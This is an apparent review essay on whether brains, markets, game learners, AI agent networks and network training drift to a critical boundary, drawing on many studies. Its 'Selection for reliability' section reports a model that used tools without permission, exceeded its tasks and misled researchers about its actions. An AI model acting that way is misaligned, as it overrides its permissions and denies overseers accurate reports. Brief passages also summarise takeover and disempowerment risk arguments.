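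Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, tested for this kind of problem. Another group had reported the same signatures of criticality in cultured neurons, slices of cortex, and anaesthetized and awake brains. Destexhe and Touboul applied that group's methods to two systems that were not critical, and both passed all the tests. They also doubt that the signature has much to do with information processing, because it appeared in such different states. This is a good point, since an anaesthetized brain is presumably not processing information at its best.

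Tian, Tan and colleagues (2022) are more sympathetic to the hypothesis in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain*. They think considerable evidence supports it, but that attempts to identify criticality from data often have validity problems.

Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, make the broadest recent case for criticality in the brain. They start from the premise that brains face selective pressure to optimize computation, and propose that development, learning and other processes all steer the brain toward one target, criticality. The Transmitter (2025) describes this target as a homeostatic set point, which the body actively restores after a disturbance, as it does with temperature. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that he and Shew can now use brain scans to measure how close a brain is to criticality.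 A convincing measure would have to classify Destexhe and Touboul's two systems as not critical.

If the measure does work, and brains do return to a set point near criticality, for example after sleep, that would be good evidence that something regulates them. It would be weaker evidence for premise 3, because regulation happens within one lifetime, while selection acts over many generations. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that animals whose brains stay closer to the set point survive or reproduce better, or that the set point moved toward criticality as brains evolved.

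### When selection leads to the edge

In these models, selection led to the boundary when organisms had to meet varied demands with limited means. Some had to represent many kinds of surroundings with one or two parameters, some had to combine several inputs, and others had to keep old cell states while adding new ones. In each case, a system specialized for one condition does badly in others, and a system near the boundary is a workable compromise.

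Without such demands, selection did not lead to the edge of chaos. Agents in uniform surroundings specialized, networks that only had to reverse a single input digit did not approach the boundary, and Mitchell and colleagues' automata evolved toward the rules that the symmetry of their task favoured. An organism can also avoid the compromise by sensing which condition it is in and switching. Many cell processes seem to work this way, since most of Park and colleagues' models are orderly inside and respond strongly to outside signals.

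Closeness to the boundary between order and chaos is weak evidence that selection favoured it. Mutation tends to make Boolean networks more chaotic, while selection for stability pushes the other way but cannot get most rules far below a sensitivity of 1, which marks the boundary. A population under these two pressures would end up near the boundary even if no organism benefited from being there. Comparing related species would give better evidence. If selection favours closeness to the boundary, species from changeable environments should have networks closer to it, by a long-run measure, than related species from stable ones.

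## Agents that adapt to one another in markets and games

Species that evolve together change one another's surroundings over many generations, and traders do the same within days or seconds. If a share price tends to rise on Fridays, traders who notice will buy on Thursday, which pushes the price up a day early and erases the pattern. Any pattern that earns money tends to disappear this way, and the remaining price changes are harder to forecast. This process can make prices unpredictable without chaos, but its simplest model does have a critical point.

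### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997 as a simplified model of a market. An odd number N of agents repeatedly choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the smaller side win a point. The agents can't communicate. They know only which side won each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible patterns. A strategy lists a choice for each pattern. *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, by Savit, Manuca and Riolo, shows a sample strategy for m = 3. It has eight entries, so it looks like the rule table of an elementary cellular automaton.

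Each agent starts with two random strategies and scores each one by how often it would have picked the winning side. In every round, it plays the strategy with the higher score.

Here is a game with five agents and m = 1. The strategy "01" means "choose 0 if side 0 won the last round and 1 if side 1 won". Agent 1 holds 00 and 10, agent 2 holds 01 and 11, agent 3 holds 01 and 00, agent 4 holds 10 and 11, and agent 5 holds 10 and 01. If an agent's two strategies are tied, it plays the one listed first.

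| Round | Last winning side | Choices of agents 1 to 5 | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 |

In round 1, side 1 wins after a win for side 0, so every strategy that recommends 1 in that situation gains a point. When the situation recurs in round 4, four of the five agents choose 1, so side 0 wins and the pattern breaks.

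The behaviour of large games depends mainly on the number of patterns per agent,

α = 2^m / N

With 101 agents, α is about 0.32 for m = 5 and 0.63 for m = 6. In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili found a transition at α ≈ 0.34, and *Minority Games* (2008) gives the more exact value of 0.3374. Above this value, one side wins more often than the other after a given pattern, so the last m outcomes help to predict the next one. At or below it, both sides win equally often after every pattern, so the last m outcomes don't help to predict the next one.

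*Minority games, evolving capitals and replicator dynamics* (2009) explains the reason roughly by comparing the number of conditions with the number of adjustments. To remove the bias after every pattern, the agents must satisfy one condition per pattern. Each agent can adjust only the share of rounds in which it plays its first strategy, and that share must stay between 0 and 1. With few agents, there aren't enough adjustments to meet all the conditions. The transition comes at about three agents per pattern (1/0.34).

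Fluctuations are smallest near the same point. If 101 agents chose sides by coin toss, the two sides would typically differ by about 10 agents. Near the transition, the difference is well below 10, so more agents win. Far below the transition, it is larger than 10 because many agents switch to similar strategies at once, as in round 4 of the example.

### Which prediction became harder

Below the transition, it becomes impossible to forecast the next winner from the last m outcomes. A forecaster who knew every agent's strategies and scores could still calculate each choice, except when an agent breaks a tie with a coin toss.

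A longer memory can also help an agent. Challet and Marsili found that below the transition, when a pattern comes up again, the group tends to do the opposite of what it did last time. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, added a single agent who remembered one more round than the others. Below the transition, this agent did better than the others, and it made a profit if α was small enough. Above the transition, the extra memory was a handicap because the agent had twice as many patterns to learn.

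According to Challet and Marsili, both kinds of regularity vanish only at the transition itself, although their simulations were too small to confirm that the reversal starts exactly there. This is some support for premise 4, that prediction is hardest at the boundary. But this boundary separates a regime in which winners tend to repeat from one in which they tend to alternate, and neither has to be chaotic. The typical imbalance is also smallest at the transition, so forecasts of how uneven the sides will be should do well there.

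### Why new traders push a market toward the transition

Nobody sets the number of traders in a real market. With 64 patterns, a market of 101 agents has α ≈ 0.63 and is predictable. This predictability attracts more agents, and each one lowers α. At about 190 agents, the market reaches the transition, and no predictability is left for newcomers to exploit.

The basic game can't show this, because most agents lose in every round and nobody would want to join. Challet, Marsili and Zhang therefore added producers, such as firms that regularly need foreign currency, which trade for reasons other than speculation. A producer has only one strategy, so its behaviour is predictable and speculators can profit from it. When speculators joined only if one of their strategies had a positive score, the game stayed on the predictable side but "almost at the transition point". More producers attracted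 more speculators.

In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues also gave traders capital that grew or shrank with their success, and replaced bankrupt traders with new ones holding random strategies. The transition still occurred, but at values of α that varied between versions of the game, for example about 0.6 in one and 0.32 in another. The value 0.34 therefore doesn't indicate where a real market's transition would be.

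Like the sandpile, such a market approaches a critical point through a balance of arrivals and departures. Under premise 3, by contrast, selection favours systems at the boundary because they work better there. A trader gets no advantage from being in a critical market, and the profits that drew traders in are nearly gone by the time the market becomes critical.

Zhang had already argued that the last bit of predictability would never disappear. In Zhang's *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets*, the edge ρ is the difference between a speculator's chances of being right and wrong, so a 55% chance of being right gives ρ = 0.1. The argument has two steps:

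1. Additional trading reduces the edge in proportion, so halving ρ takes twice the volume of trading.
2. A speculator who wants the fastest long-run growth should bet a fraction ρ of their capital. When the edge halves, each speculator bets half as much.

The capital needed therefore grows as 1/ρ², so halving the edge takes four times the capital, and removing it completely would take an infinite amount. Zhang calls such markets marginally efficient. The exponent of 2 depends on a simple assumption about how trading erodes the edge, and Zhang derives an exponent of 3 under a different one. The conclusion that a small edge remains depends less on that assumption, because speculators have little reason to commit more capital for a shrinking return, but it doesn't locate a critical value. Zhang later argued, in *Why Financial Markets Will Remain Marginally Inefficient?*, that some participants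 keep adding predictable behaviour from outside the market.

### Cancelling every signal can amplify what remains

In the minority game, fluctuations are mild when agents have just removed the last predictable pattern. The physicists Felix Patzelt and Klaus Pawelzik argue that this state can be unstable.

A person balancing a stick on a fingertip learns how the stick responds by watching it tilt. If it barely tilts, there is little to learn from, and the person may mistake a random wobble for a real movement. Suppose that at each step a deviation x from balance is multiplied by an unknown factor a, and that a random push η is added. A controller estimates the factor as â and cancels that part of the movement, which leaves

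x′ = (a − â)x + η

If the controller estimates a from the last step alone, the random push η makes the estimate wrong by η/x. When the deviation x was ten times the push, the error is 0.1 and the next correction works well. When x was a tenth of the push, the error is 10, so the next correction makes the deviation ten times larger instead of removing it. The next mistake can therefore be larger when the system was closer to balance. Deviations under a hundredth of the push happen about a tenth as often as those under a tenth, so jumps ten times as large are very roughly a tenth as frequent, as in a power law. A controller that averaged over many past steps would make smaller mistakes but respond more slowly to changes in a.

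*An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) models a market in which each agent stands for a trading strategy. An agent buys or sells depending on the current public information, using a fixed share of its money or stock, and the ratio of demand to supply sets the price. Successful strategies get richer and so have more influence on later prices. Patzelt and Pawelzik proved that, when the information is random and comes from outside the market, this redistribution makes the market learn to minimize predictable price changes.

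They then compared two sources of information. With random signals from outside, price changes shrank to a narrow, bell-shaped distribution. When the information was instead the direction of recent price changes, the average change also shrank, but a few extreme changes remained. The distribution of changes had a power-law tail close to that of daily changes in the Dow Jones index since 1900, and large changes came in clusters, as they do in real markets.

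The largest changes followed patterns that had not occurred for a long time. The traders had cancelled the market's response only to recent patterns, so a small disturbance that produced a rare pattern could set off a large move. The results were similar over a wide range of adaptation speeds, so the speed did not need to be finely tuned. The market was calmer than before in most periods, but the next large event was no easier to predict.

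The match with the Dow Jones is encouraging but weak evidence, because other models also produce heavy tails and clustering. The minority game with capital, for example, shows both near the transition. Patzelt and Pawelzik write that confirming their theory would require identifying the information patterns that cause large moves in a real market.

### Learning that never settles

Agents can also fail to settle because each one's adjustments keep changing the best choices for the others. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player uses rock too often, the other shifts toward paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first player, and so on. The Nash equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time.

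Suppose each player continuously shifts toward moves that do better than that player's average, so that the logarithm of each move's probability grows at the rate

(the move's payoff) − (the player's average payoff)

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the payoffs of the three moves against any opponent add up to zero. The logarithm of the product of one player's three probabilities therefore changes at a rate of −3 times that player's average payoff. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' changes cancel, and the product of all six probabilities stays constant. This product is 1/729 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it, and no probability ever falls to zero. The same argument works if a tie gives the two players equal and opposite payoffs.

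Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that players who learn this way can follow a simple or complex path, depending on where they start. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, they found chaos in the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Even a very simple game can therefore produce play whose exact later state is unpredictable, although its averages are easy to predict. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* reports that players in this case achieve their equilibrium payoffs on average over time. It also describes a different kind of chaos in large populations that learn with a fixed step size, where agents coordinate badly and do worse than at equilibrium even on average.

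Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*) studied two-player games with many possible moves and random payoffs. They found that learning should not be expected to settle under a large range of conditions. The resulting chaos can have so many dimensions that the players' strategies are "effectively random".

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this work to more players. The result depended largely on how strongly players responded to past payoffs relative to how quickly they forgot them, and on how far their interests conflicted. When players forgot quickly, play settled at a single fixed point, and complex behaviour became more likely as their effective memory lengthened. With long memories, there were cycles or chaos in competitive games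 and many different fixed points in cooperative ones.

In games with random payoffs, the range of conditions in which play settles at a fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows without limit. These games have a boundary between settled and unsettled play, but nothing in the learning process moves players toward it. A large group of competitive learners is more likely to end up well inside the unsettled regime, so the result counts against the idea that adaptation leads to the edge. This finding depends on the payoffs being random, whereas real games often have rules that make good play easier to find.

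Experiments with people have found cycles rather than chaos. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reported persistent cycles in groups whose members played in random pairs. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) used a game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups settled into stable cycles, although economists had argued that reasoning about others' reasoning would bring play to an equilibrium. Players reasoned ahead by only about two steps. Both games had simple rules, so the experiments do not test what happens in Galla and Farmer's complicated games.

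### Evidence from real markets

Zhang looked for predictable patterns in daily closing values of the New York Stock Exchange index from 1966 to 1998. After a rise, a fall and another rise, the index rose again about 65% of the time. The advantage from such patterns shrank over successive eight-year periods, as the argument about competition implies. In 1996 exchange-rate data, recorded whenever a rate had moved by 100 points (the smallest units of the quoted price), a rise and then a fall were followed by another rise about 70% of the time, or about two-thirds after allowing for changes during the year. At the two-thirds rate, three trades of 100 points would on average bring two wins and a loss, for a gain of 100 points, or at least 70 after trading costs of up to 10 points each.

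These figures probably overstate the trading edge. Zhang notes that several other currency pairs had no interesting patterns and that the patterns were weaker in early 1998. A search across many patterns and markets will also find some by chance. An index can seem predictable only because some of its shares have not traded since the latest news. But *Collective dynamics of stock market efficiency* also reports that real share prices can be correlated over short periods, which leaves some room for prediction. A small, shrinking edge fits Zhang's account, but it would also fit a market with no critical point, where traders stop once the profit no longer covers their costs.

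A separate dispute concerns whether trading itself is close to critical. Researchers often use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event, such as a trade or price change, temporarily makes further events more likely:

rate of events = background rate + extra rate caused by past events

The branching ratio of a Hawkes process, n, plays the same role as σ did for avalanches. If the background rate is constant and n is below 1, n is also the share of events that earlier events caused, so n = 0.9 means nine out of ten. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) proposed using n to measure how much a market reacts to itself, with the aim of predicting flash crashes. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) notes that a process with n exactly 1 is properly defined only if its background rate is zero. A market that receives any outside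 news could therefore be near this critical point but not exactly at it.

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) argues for criticality in markets, while *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) warns that the way researchers fit the Hawkes model can make markets appear critical when they are not.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate, the variance of the number of events in a long period is 1/(1 − n)² times the average, so

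n = 1 − √(average / variance)

Now suppose that no event triggers any other, so the true n is 0. The market is quiet half the time, averaging 50 events per period, and busy the other half, averaging 150. The overall average is 100, and the variance is 2,600, of which 100 comes from chance and 2,500 from the alternation. The formula then gives n ≈ 0.80, and a researcher would conclude that 80% of the events were reactions. Real trading has busy and quiet hours, so any estimate has to separate their effect from that of reactions.

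Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, made n much simpler to estimate and reproduced earlier results with their method. They concluded that any measure of how strongly markets react to themselves must at least account for the time scale. They think real markets are probably more complicated than the model, for example because the effects of events may not simply add up.

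Even a reliable estimate of n near 1 would not confirm the minority game's account. It would mean that trades set off long chains of further trades, as topplings do in a sandpile, whereas the minority game's transition concerns whether past outcomes predict future ones. A market could be near one of these critical points and far from the other. Challet, Chessa and colleagues proposed a more relevant test for real markets but did not carry it out. Near the minority game's transition, price changes keep their heavy tails even when summed over long periods, so the time they take to approach a bell curve indicates how far the market is from the transition.

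### What the mechanism needs

The minority game has a transition only if agents compete over patterns they share. Challet and Marsili found that if the majority wins instead of the minority, every agent sticks to one strategy and the game freezes. There is also no transition if each agent's two strategies are exact opposites, because then no agent has a fixed habit that others can exploit. *Structure-preserving desynchronization of minority games* (2009) reports that the transition survives many changes to the rules, but not if all agents allow for the effect of their own choices on the result. Small traders may reasonably ignore this effect, but it is too large for a big fund to ignore.

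Adaptation also has to be faster than the patterns change. If producers changed their habits every week and speculators needed a month to notice, the speculators would never remove the predictability. But fast adaptation makes overcorrection more likely, as in the stick example. In the learning games, players settle into stable strategies when they respond weakly to past payoffs and soon forget them.

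The number of agents matters more for removing predictable patterns than for producing chaos. Two players can learn chaotically in rock-paper-scissors, but the minority game needs about three agents per pattern before the public history becomes useless for prediction. A market with 1,000 patterns and 50 speculators would remain predictable however cleverly the speculators chose between their strategies.

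## Selection among AI agents

Traders in the minority game bring their market close to a critical point because each looks for patterns in what the others do. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, could do the same to one another. The argument that selection would push a population of them into a hard-to-predict regime has four steps:

1. Agents differ, and developers and users copy, retrain or drop them according to their results.
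2. Agents interact densely, so one agent's output becomes another's input.
3. Selection rewards agents that act fast and exploit patterns in what others do.
4. The population therefore moves into a regime where its behaviour is hard to predict.

Selection probably acts on AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes several ways this can happen: agents copy their peers' successful behaviour, users adopt or discard agents, and developers replace them. It is less certain that agents vary much, because many run on the same few models, and retraining a model changes all the agents built on it at once.

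It is less clear which traits selection favours. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) suggests that delays and the cost of processing text favour agents that finish a task with less text, but it offers this evolutionary comparison as a way of thinking, not a tested claim. Such selection could make agents exchange fewer messages, which would weaken the second step.

The conclusion also does not follow from the other three steps. They describe a push away from order, but not the opposing push from the chaotic side that a population would need to stay at the edge. In the learning games with random payoffs, large groups of competitive players ended up well inside the unsettled regime.

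### Nearby worries that do not need an edge

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on it, argues that the conditions for natural selection apply to AIs and that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI might help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. The argument concerns which traits spread, and it would apply equally to an ecosystem with very regular dynamics.

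Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over key societal systems and end in existential catastrophe. This erosion could be slow and easy to foresee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls for simulations of different selection pressures, and cites early work in which some language models responded much more than others to pressure that promotes cooperation. These concerns are compatible with evolution to the edge of chaos but do not depend on it.

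### Learning agents that settle near the edge

The best evidence that selection can push a system toward the edge of chaos from both sides comes from *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, which simulates 256 abstract agents that don't use language models. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Every pair of agents has a fixed random tie that rewards them either for matching or for differing, and no set of choices satisfies every tie. Agents learn from their rewards, and each has a "temperature" that determines how often it tries the action it rates as worse. At every step, a newcomer with no experience and a random temperature between 0 and 2 replaces the least fit agent.

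To find the boundary, the researchers ran two copies of the population with the same random numbers, changed one agent's action in one copy, and counted how many agents then acted differently. The growth rate of that number is a branching ratio. In populations without replacement, where all agents had the same temperature, the ratio rose from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.05 to 1.28 at 1.4, passing 1 at a temperature of about 0.30.

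With replacement, populations that started hot, mixed or mildly cold all settled at a branching ratio of about 0.95, and larger populations came closer to 1. Newcomers of every temperature keep arriving, so in a steady state each kind must die at the rate it arrives. Cold agents, which rarely explore, die only when a very large cascade makes their settled choice a bad one, and such cascades almost never happen well below the edge. Well above it, some hotter agent is nearly always doing worse than the cold ones and dies first, so cold agents accumulate and the branching ratio falls.

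This model does much better than Packard's experiment on the four tests, since it locates the boundary separately and measures sensitivity directly. The result also survived when newcomers inherited their temperature from successful agents. But three details limit what it says about AI:

- A population that started almost frozen stayed at about 0.85 and never reached the edge.
- The evolving population earned more than any population with a single fixed temperature. When the researchers kept the evolved temperatures but stopped replacing agents, the population did worse than the best fixed temperature. The advantage therefore came from the continuing replacement and not from the evolved temperatures alone.
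- Temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 2 already give a branching ratio of 1.03. A control that replaced agents at random might therefore also end up near 1, whereas the comparison populations had no replacement at all.

The mechanism also requires that selection always remove the single worst agent, and that the system contain a group of agents that only system-wide events can dislodge. A company that retires a whole product line at once does not fit these conditions well.

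### Cascades on networks of agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social media platform where only AI agents post, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. The number of comments per post had a heavy tail, with most posts receiving few comments and a small number receiving very many.

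Over the whole period, a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) fitted this tail better than a pure power law. During the launch phase alone, the tail was consistent with a pure power law. If a system organizes itself toward a critical point, its tail should fit a power law better over time, not worse. But activity also fell steeply after the launch, so the two periods differ in other ways.

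The researchers also tested directly for critical branching. In a critical branching process, the depth of a discussion (its longest chain of replies) and its width both grow as the square root of the number of comments, so a discussion with four times as many comments should be about twice as deep. On Moltbook, depth grew only as the number of comments to the power 0.1, so a discussion with four times as many comments was about 15% deeper. Almost all of the extra comments widened the discussion instead. The median depth was 3.

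*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found that most threads are minimal or wide but shallow, so an agent's comment seldom sets off a long chain of replies. This is evidence against the assumption of dense interaction. The branching test left out threads with 100 or more comments. These are only 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments, so the largest cascades could behave differently.

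*MoltGraph* (2026) found that almost all of the 11,874 agents in its 30-day sample belonged to one connected network, and that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement. The numbers of connections per agent were heavy-tailed, but pure power laws fitted them poorly. This matters for a warning by De Marzo and colleagues, who write that misinformation on Moltbook has no epidemic threshold, so it can persist however rarely agents pass it on. In the standard theory of such networks the threshold is

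average number of links / average squared number of links

The threshold falls to zero only if the average squared number of links grows without limit, as it does for some pure power laws. If the tail is cut off, the threshold is small but not zero.

Heavy tails can also arise from imitation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used a copying model with one free parameter to reproduce a heavy-tailed pattern in another real population of agents. In the *World Model Science* experiments, which found no sharp critical regime, a similarly simple mechanism, the persistence of errors, explained part of the avalanche structure. Studies of real agent cascades have found heavy tails but no critical boundary.

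### Agreement and group size

Experiments on how agents reach agreement have found boundaries. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) let groups of language-model agents choose between options when no information favoured either one. The outcome depended on a "majority force" β, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. In the simplest version of such a model, if m is the difference between the two camps' shares, the average difference after everyone updates is

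m′ = tanh(βm)

For small m this is close to βm, so a small majority grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. At β = 1.5, the group ends up split about 93 to 7. At β = 0.8, a 60–40 split shrinks to about 58–42 and then 56–44.

Agents' tendency to follow the majority weakens as groups grow, so each model has a critical group size beyond which agreement does not emerge. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) puts this size at about 50 agents for Llama-3-70B and at 1,000 or more for stronger models. The boundary between agreement and disagreement is more like a magnet's critical temperature than the edge of chaos. Adding agents moves a group across this boundary, and nothing in the experiment keeps the group there.

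Large groups can also be easier to forecast than small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words. In small groups, early chance events largely decided which word won, but above a threshold size, every run with the same model and word pair ended with the same word. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a consensus. As populations grew from 100 to 10,000 agents, the results became more regular and the required share approached the value that a simple averaged theory predicts.

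*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calculates a group's transition point from measurements on a single agent and the number of sources each member reads. The calculation worked better for some models than for others. Groups of one model crossed the predicted transition points, while groups of another followed whatever a claim asserted, whether or not it was true. Where the calculation works, a forecaster can locate the boundary in advance.

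Itkin also asks when a single average agent can stand in for a whole population. If all agents react to the same global signal, such as an inflation rate, the error of the shortcut shrinks as 1/√N for N agents. If agents react only to their neighbours, it does not shrink and may even grow. Errors also accumulate over time. If one step of the shortcut adds an error of at most ε and multiplies existing errors by at most L, the error after T steps is at most

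ε (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

The upper limit on the forecast error never exceeds 10ε when L = 0.9, but it is over 1,100ε after 50 steps when L = 1.1. So long-range forecasts of the population's averages are guaranteed to be reliable when errors shrink, but not when errors can grow.

### Small changes to a committee's input

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can make the model pick the other one, which then stays in the transcript that every later agent reads. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds these positions by the gap between the top two tokens, then tests whether slightly altering the network's internal signals there changes the later discussion.

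Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested how a committee of five AI agents responds when a policy question is reworded or reformatted without changing its meaning. The agents discussed the question for 20 rounds and had to recommend one of three options. The researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware with all randomness removed, so exact reruns were identical. They then tried 19 variations of the question. On nearly all of the 12 questions, the committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

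They measured the rate as the slope of the logarithm of the average distance between runs, which works like a Lyapunov exponent. For commercial models, where even identical inputs gave different runs at the least random setting, they reported these slopes for a health-policy question:

| Committee | Slope per round | Growth of the distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | about 1.5 times |
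| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | about 2.5 times |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | about 5 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | about 2.4 times |

Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and their results don't require it. Preferences among three options can only move so far apart, so their divergence has to stop growing. A committee that always settles on one of three recommendations is an ordered system with several resting points. Two nearly identical questions can still fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two of these points, which makes the final outcome hard to predict even without chaos. Some of the sensitivity also exists before discussion, since agents who judged alone sometimes changed their answers too, though often less.

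In the experiment, the slope fell on all four questions tested when agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15. The experiment did not locate a boundary, but varying the memory length in steps could show where the slope passes zero. Shorter memory also takes less compute, so selection for low compute use could make committees more stable.

### The edge of stability in a single network

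The best-documented case of an AI system that moves to a boundary by itself occurs in the training of a single network. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, or loss. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step has a fixed size η. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. One step turns x into

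x′ = (1 − ηS) x

If the curvature S is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, x moves closer to the minimum. If S is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.02, the threshold is 100. Each step multiplies x by −0.98 at a curvature of 99 and by −1.02 at 101.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that the maximum curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run.

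Feedback keeps the curvature near the threshold. When the curvature rises above it, the weights swing back and forth more and more widely. The curvature of real loss surfaces varies from place to place, and wide swings push the weights toward flatter regions. The curvature then drops, the swings die down, and the curvature resumes its usual rise.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) predicts the path of the weights averaged over these swings. For a single swinging direction, let v be the mean square of the swings, ∇L the gradient of the loss and ∇S the gradient of the curvature. The average movement per step is then

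−η (∇L + ½ v ∇S)

The curvature stays at 2/η on average, so v must be just large enough to cancel its rise:

v = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

This smooth path closely matches the long-run course of training, and a forecaster can follow it without tracking individual swings. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) later connected this theory with related ones.

The edge of stability supports part of the edge-of-chaos idea, because a system reaches a boundary that nobody aimed for. But it gets there through feedback, as a sandpile does, without competition among networks. Researchers can still predict the average path there. The boundary separates swings that shrink from swings that grow during training, so reaching it is little evidence of whether the finished network is sensitive to its inputs.

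Activity inside a trained network can also have a branching ratio. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) found that training brought small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, close to a ratio of 1. Larger networks had lower ratios. If that trend holds for other kinds of network, making them larger moves them away from the boundary at 1.

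### Selection for reliability

Buyers, developers and regulators also select against agents that behave unpredictably. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model the following month. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

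According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not give up easily when it met an obstacle. The model sometimes went too far to finish a task, for example by trying to use a tool without permission. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had respected more safety limits than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so reliability does not improve steadily from one version to the next.

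OpenAI dropped this version but may train its base further to make later models. Selection for reliability therefore removed one variant without ending its lineage, and later models would have a new target to meet. Selection also acts only on what testers can see. In the same tests, the model was more inclined to mislead people about what it had done, and a less thorough developer might have selected for models that report good behavior rather than models that behave well.

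This case shows that there is a pressure against speed and persistence as well as one toward them, though a single case cannot show which is stronger across an industry. A simple model can show how the two balance.

### Who bears the losses

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An operator runs a network of agents and chooses the branching ratio σ of their actions. Higher σ means more work without human involvement, and the gain is bσ. Errors travel along the same links, so an error grows into a cascade of 1/(1 − σ) actions on average, each of which costs c. The operator pays a share s of the loss, and other people pay the rest. The operator's profit is

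bσ − sc / (1 − σ)

Profit is highest where a small increase in σ adds as much loss as gain, which gives

σ* = 1 − √(sc / b)

With b = 100 and c = 1, the results are:

| Operator's share of losses | σ chosen | Mean cascade | Operator's profit | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 75 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 98 | −1 |

An operator who pays for all the losses stops well short of the critical point, while one who pays for almost none moves so close to it that the losses wipe out the whole benefit. Selection leads to the same point as deliberate choice if less profitable operators copy more profitable ones. Liability rules could therefore change how close operators settle to the critical point without anyone regulating σ directly.

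Sharing a network has the same effect as escaping liability. If 100 equal operators share one network and split its losses evenly, each bears 1% of the harm that its own extra links cause. All of them push σ to 0.99, although each would earn more if they all stopped at 0.90.

Short track records make this worse. If the number of actions that each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, cascades at σ = 0.99 average 100 actions with a standard deviation of nearly 1,000. A few huge cascades cause most of the loss, so an operator who judges by recent months will usually see less damage than the long-run average and raise σ too far.

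Congestion works in the opposite direction. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) models an AI system that takes in its own output and makes more errors under heavier load. It collapses when

σ (1 + θx) = 1

where θx measures how strongly the load x feeds back into errors. If θx is 0.25, the collapse comes at σ = 0.8, and an operator heading for 0.90 never gets there. Nothing in that model tunes the system to σ = 1.

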